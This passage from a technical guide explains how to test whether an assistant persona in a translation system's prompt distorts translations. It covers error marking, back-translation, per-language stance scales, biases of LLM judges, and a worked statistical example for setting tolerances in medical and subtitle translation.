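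Standard quality scores tracked style poorly, so an operator who relies on them alone could miss a large change in tone. When Havaldar and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of native writing in a matching style, its score for preserving formality rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Bilingual readers preferred these translations 63 percent of the time over ones made with a detailed instruction to preserve style. Yet the GEMBA score, a mark out of 100 given by a language model, fell slightly from 97.5 to 97.1, and the score from COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, fell from 0.81 to 0.80.

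Translations drift towards neutral even without a persona, so a blunt persona may bring the translation of an angry letter closer to the original's tone. The tester therefore has to compare each output with the source as well as with the persona-free version. The spread of the scores matters as much as their average, because a bland corporate persona could make rude texts politer and warm texts cooler without changing average politeness.

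### Marking errors and translating back

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a reader marks each error in a text and records its type, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and its severity. A major error commonly counts five times as much as a minor one. In a leak test, it is best to report each type separately, because a single total doesn't distinguish a wrong dose from several clumsy phrases.

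Language models can do the marking, but they are weak at classifying style errors and spotting omissions. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) found that GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment, while people marked 1.59. It often misclassified style errors, and it failed to identify omissions until the prompt included an example of one.

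Omissions are easy to miss because they leave no wrong word in the output. Testers can catch them more reliably by listing, before the test, everything the translation must keep from each source: who did what, the numbers, the negations, the qualifications and who holds each opinion. A checker then compares every output with the list. For summaries, the tester can also count which optional facts each persona keeps. A transcript needs a word-by-word check against the recording, including the silences.

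For judging tone, comparing two translations directly works better than marking the errors in each. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of Chinese translations in which people had judged one closer to the source's style. An automatic MQM error marker agreed with those judgments on only 3.0 percent of pairs translated from English and 5.4 percent from Russian, probably because it usually found no style errors in either translation. DeepSeek-R1, asked directly which version was better, agreed on 61.4 and 66.3 percent. The marker ran on the much older GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the gap.

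When a model compares items in pairs, testers should show it each pair in both orders. Across the seven models Gao and colleagues tested, swapping the order changed more than 30 percent of the judgments on translations from English.

A tester who can't read the target language can have another model, without a persona, translate the outputs back. This helps find missing facts. Burkert and colleagues had three small models score how well round-trip translations preserved meaning, and the models' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of professional linguists. But the back-translation can cancel an error in the first translation or add one to a faithful translation. The models were also instructed to ignore style. A back-translator that tends towards neutral wording might turn "rammed through" back into "passed", which would hide the leak.

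### Finding the neutral point in each language

A stance classifier, which rates how far a text favours one side, can measure political slant across many outputs. The Polarization Index from the news experiments is another option for summaries. But a classifier needs a neutral point, and a neutral point that works in English may not work in Spanish.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure, separately for each language, which side a model leans toward when asked to write neutrally. Eleven models wrote roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the two sides, then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

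Differences between passages from the same combination accounted for 88 percent of the variation, largely because their prompts were worded differently. Language accounted for 62 percent of the remaining, systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12 percent. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a tester can't correct for Spanish, for example, by subtracting one fixed number.

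To check the scale, Amayuelas and colleagues had three people rate passages in four languages without seeing the scores. For individual passages, the scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34, while two people's ratings of the same English passages correlated at 0.64. The averages for each topic correlated better, at 0.51 to 0.77. The classifier can therefore detect a shift in the average, but its score for any single text is unreliable.

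To adapt this method, a tester could have a model without a persona write passages in the target language for and against each position, then place the translations on the resulting scale. The study didn't cover translations, so the tester should first confirm that the scale can detect slanted ones, using translations from the condition that requests Rosa's voice.

Using two opposed personas makes the test less dependent on where the neutral point is. If their translations of the same speech differ by more than the noise floor, at least one persona has leaked.

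### Judges that share the model's habits

A judge model may have the same biases as the model it is judging. If both treat "rammed through" as an ordinary way of saying "passed", the judge will not flag the leak.

Judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference in blind tests, but its judges compared selections from a shared list rather than prose. Judges favouring a familiar style would explain both results. The second study also found that judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when the label was false, so testers should still hide the labels.

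This preference may not cancel out in a leak test, even though the same model writes both versions. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), the judge built into the translation system gave higher scores than a separate judge in all 12 test conditions, but the difference ranged from 1.94 to 6.79 points. A judge might similarly mark Rosa's translation down just because it sounds less like the model's usual writing.

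Using judges from several developers helps, as long as the tester looks at each judge's scores separately. When Ji and colleagues changed the judge in their comparison of answers with and without a role, two measures changed sign. One of the three judges that Amayuelas and colleagues tried rated its own model's writing 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family, so choosing a different model from the same developer may not be enough.

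The best check is a sample labelled by people. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) relies on models to judge 3,000 translations, but compares their labels with 500 that its author assigned. In a leak test, bilingual readers should see the source and two unlabelled translations in random order, and say whether the meaning or tone differs and which version is closer to the source. Some pairs should be two persona-free translations, to measure how often readers report a difference when no persona was involved.

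Even careful readers sometimes disagree. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, three annotators agreed less on style (0.57 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on faithfulness (0.66 to 0.81).

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has the system translate 200 texts three times, twice without a persona and once with a persona named Rosa. Readers who don't know which translations used the persona find that 8 texts change in meaning between the two persona-free runs, and 22 change between the first persona-free run and the Rosa run. Four texts are in both groups.

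| | Changed with Rosa | Unchanged with Rosa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed between persona-free runs | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Unchanged between persona-free runs | 18 | 174 | 192 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The noise floor is 8/200, or 4 percent, and the rate with Rosa is 22/200, or 11 percent. The excess is therefore 7 percentage points. Because both comparisons use the same texts, the margin of error depends on the texts that changed in only one of them, 18 with Rosa and 4 without:

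Excess = (18 − 4) / 200 = 0.07

Standard error = √(18 + 4 − (18 − 4)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.023

95% interval = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.023 ≈ 0.025 to 0.115

Rosa probably raises the rate of changed meaning by between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points. If she had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4 percent of the time.

The four texts in both groups may contain difficult sentences that are translated differently on every run, or the first persona-free run, which both comparisons use, may have contained an odd translation. A third persona-free run would help settle this.

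The result shows that Rosa changes translations, but some changes may be improvements, so a reader still has to compare the 18 texts with their sources. The tester should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with four personas and several measures, one comparison may well exceed the noise floor by chance.

### Setting a tolerance

The tester should decide how much change is acceptable before seeing the results, and require the whole uncertainty interval around the measured change to fall within that limit. Burkert and colleagues did this when they checked whether changing the temperature affected their scores, allowing a difference of up to 5 percent of the scale. One model's translation scores differed by only 4.0 percent, but the interval reached 5.2 percent, so the model failed the check.

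For a medical leaflet, doses, warnings and negations need an error limit close to zero. Rosa fails because even the low end of her interval is 2.5 points. A clean result on 200 texts wouldn't be enough either, because the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, or 1.5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 error-free texts, so a qualified person should still check every leaflet. A slightly friendlier tone may be harmless, as long as "do not take" doesn't become "try not to take".

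More changes of meaning are acceptable in film subtitles, because translators already shorten lines to fit the screen. A limit of 10 points might be reasonable for small changes that don't affect the plot. Rosa's estimate of 7 is below that limit, but her interval reaches 11.5, so the system hasn't passed. With about 450 texts and the same rates, the interval would end just under 10. The limit for tone should be stricter, since polite threats from a villain can ruin a scene.

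### Long conversations and very small leaks

A persona may affect a translation differently after a long chat. In four of the models that Ji and colleagues tested, scores for avoiding unsupported details fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first turn and the second. Later turns are hard to compare, though, because the simulated user responded to different answers and the conversations diverged.

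A tester can avoid this by writing the conversation in advance and inserting the same translation request after 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns. The persona may leak from the earlier replies as well as from the system prompt. To separate the two, the tester can write one version of the chat in Rosa's voice and one in a plain voice, then run each with and without her instruction. If Rosa's replies affect the translation even without her instruction, a scope clause may not be enough, and the operator should translate in a fresh conversation.

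Some leaks are too small to find in 200 articles. Suppose a persona raises the share of articles with a loaded verb from 2 percent to 3 percent. In 200 articles, that is about 6 instead of 4, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 articles, it is about 300 instead of 200, and the margin of error on the difference of one percentage point is less than half a point. A news service that translates a million articles a year would publish about 10,000 extra articles with loaded verbs, and readers would have no reason to suspect any one of them.

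Software can count words on this scale, but a search through thousands of words will turn up some that differ by chance. The tester should look for suspicious words in one half of the articles, then count them in the other half. People can then read a sample of the sentences containing those words to check whether the sources were just as harsh.
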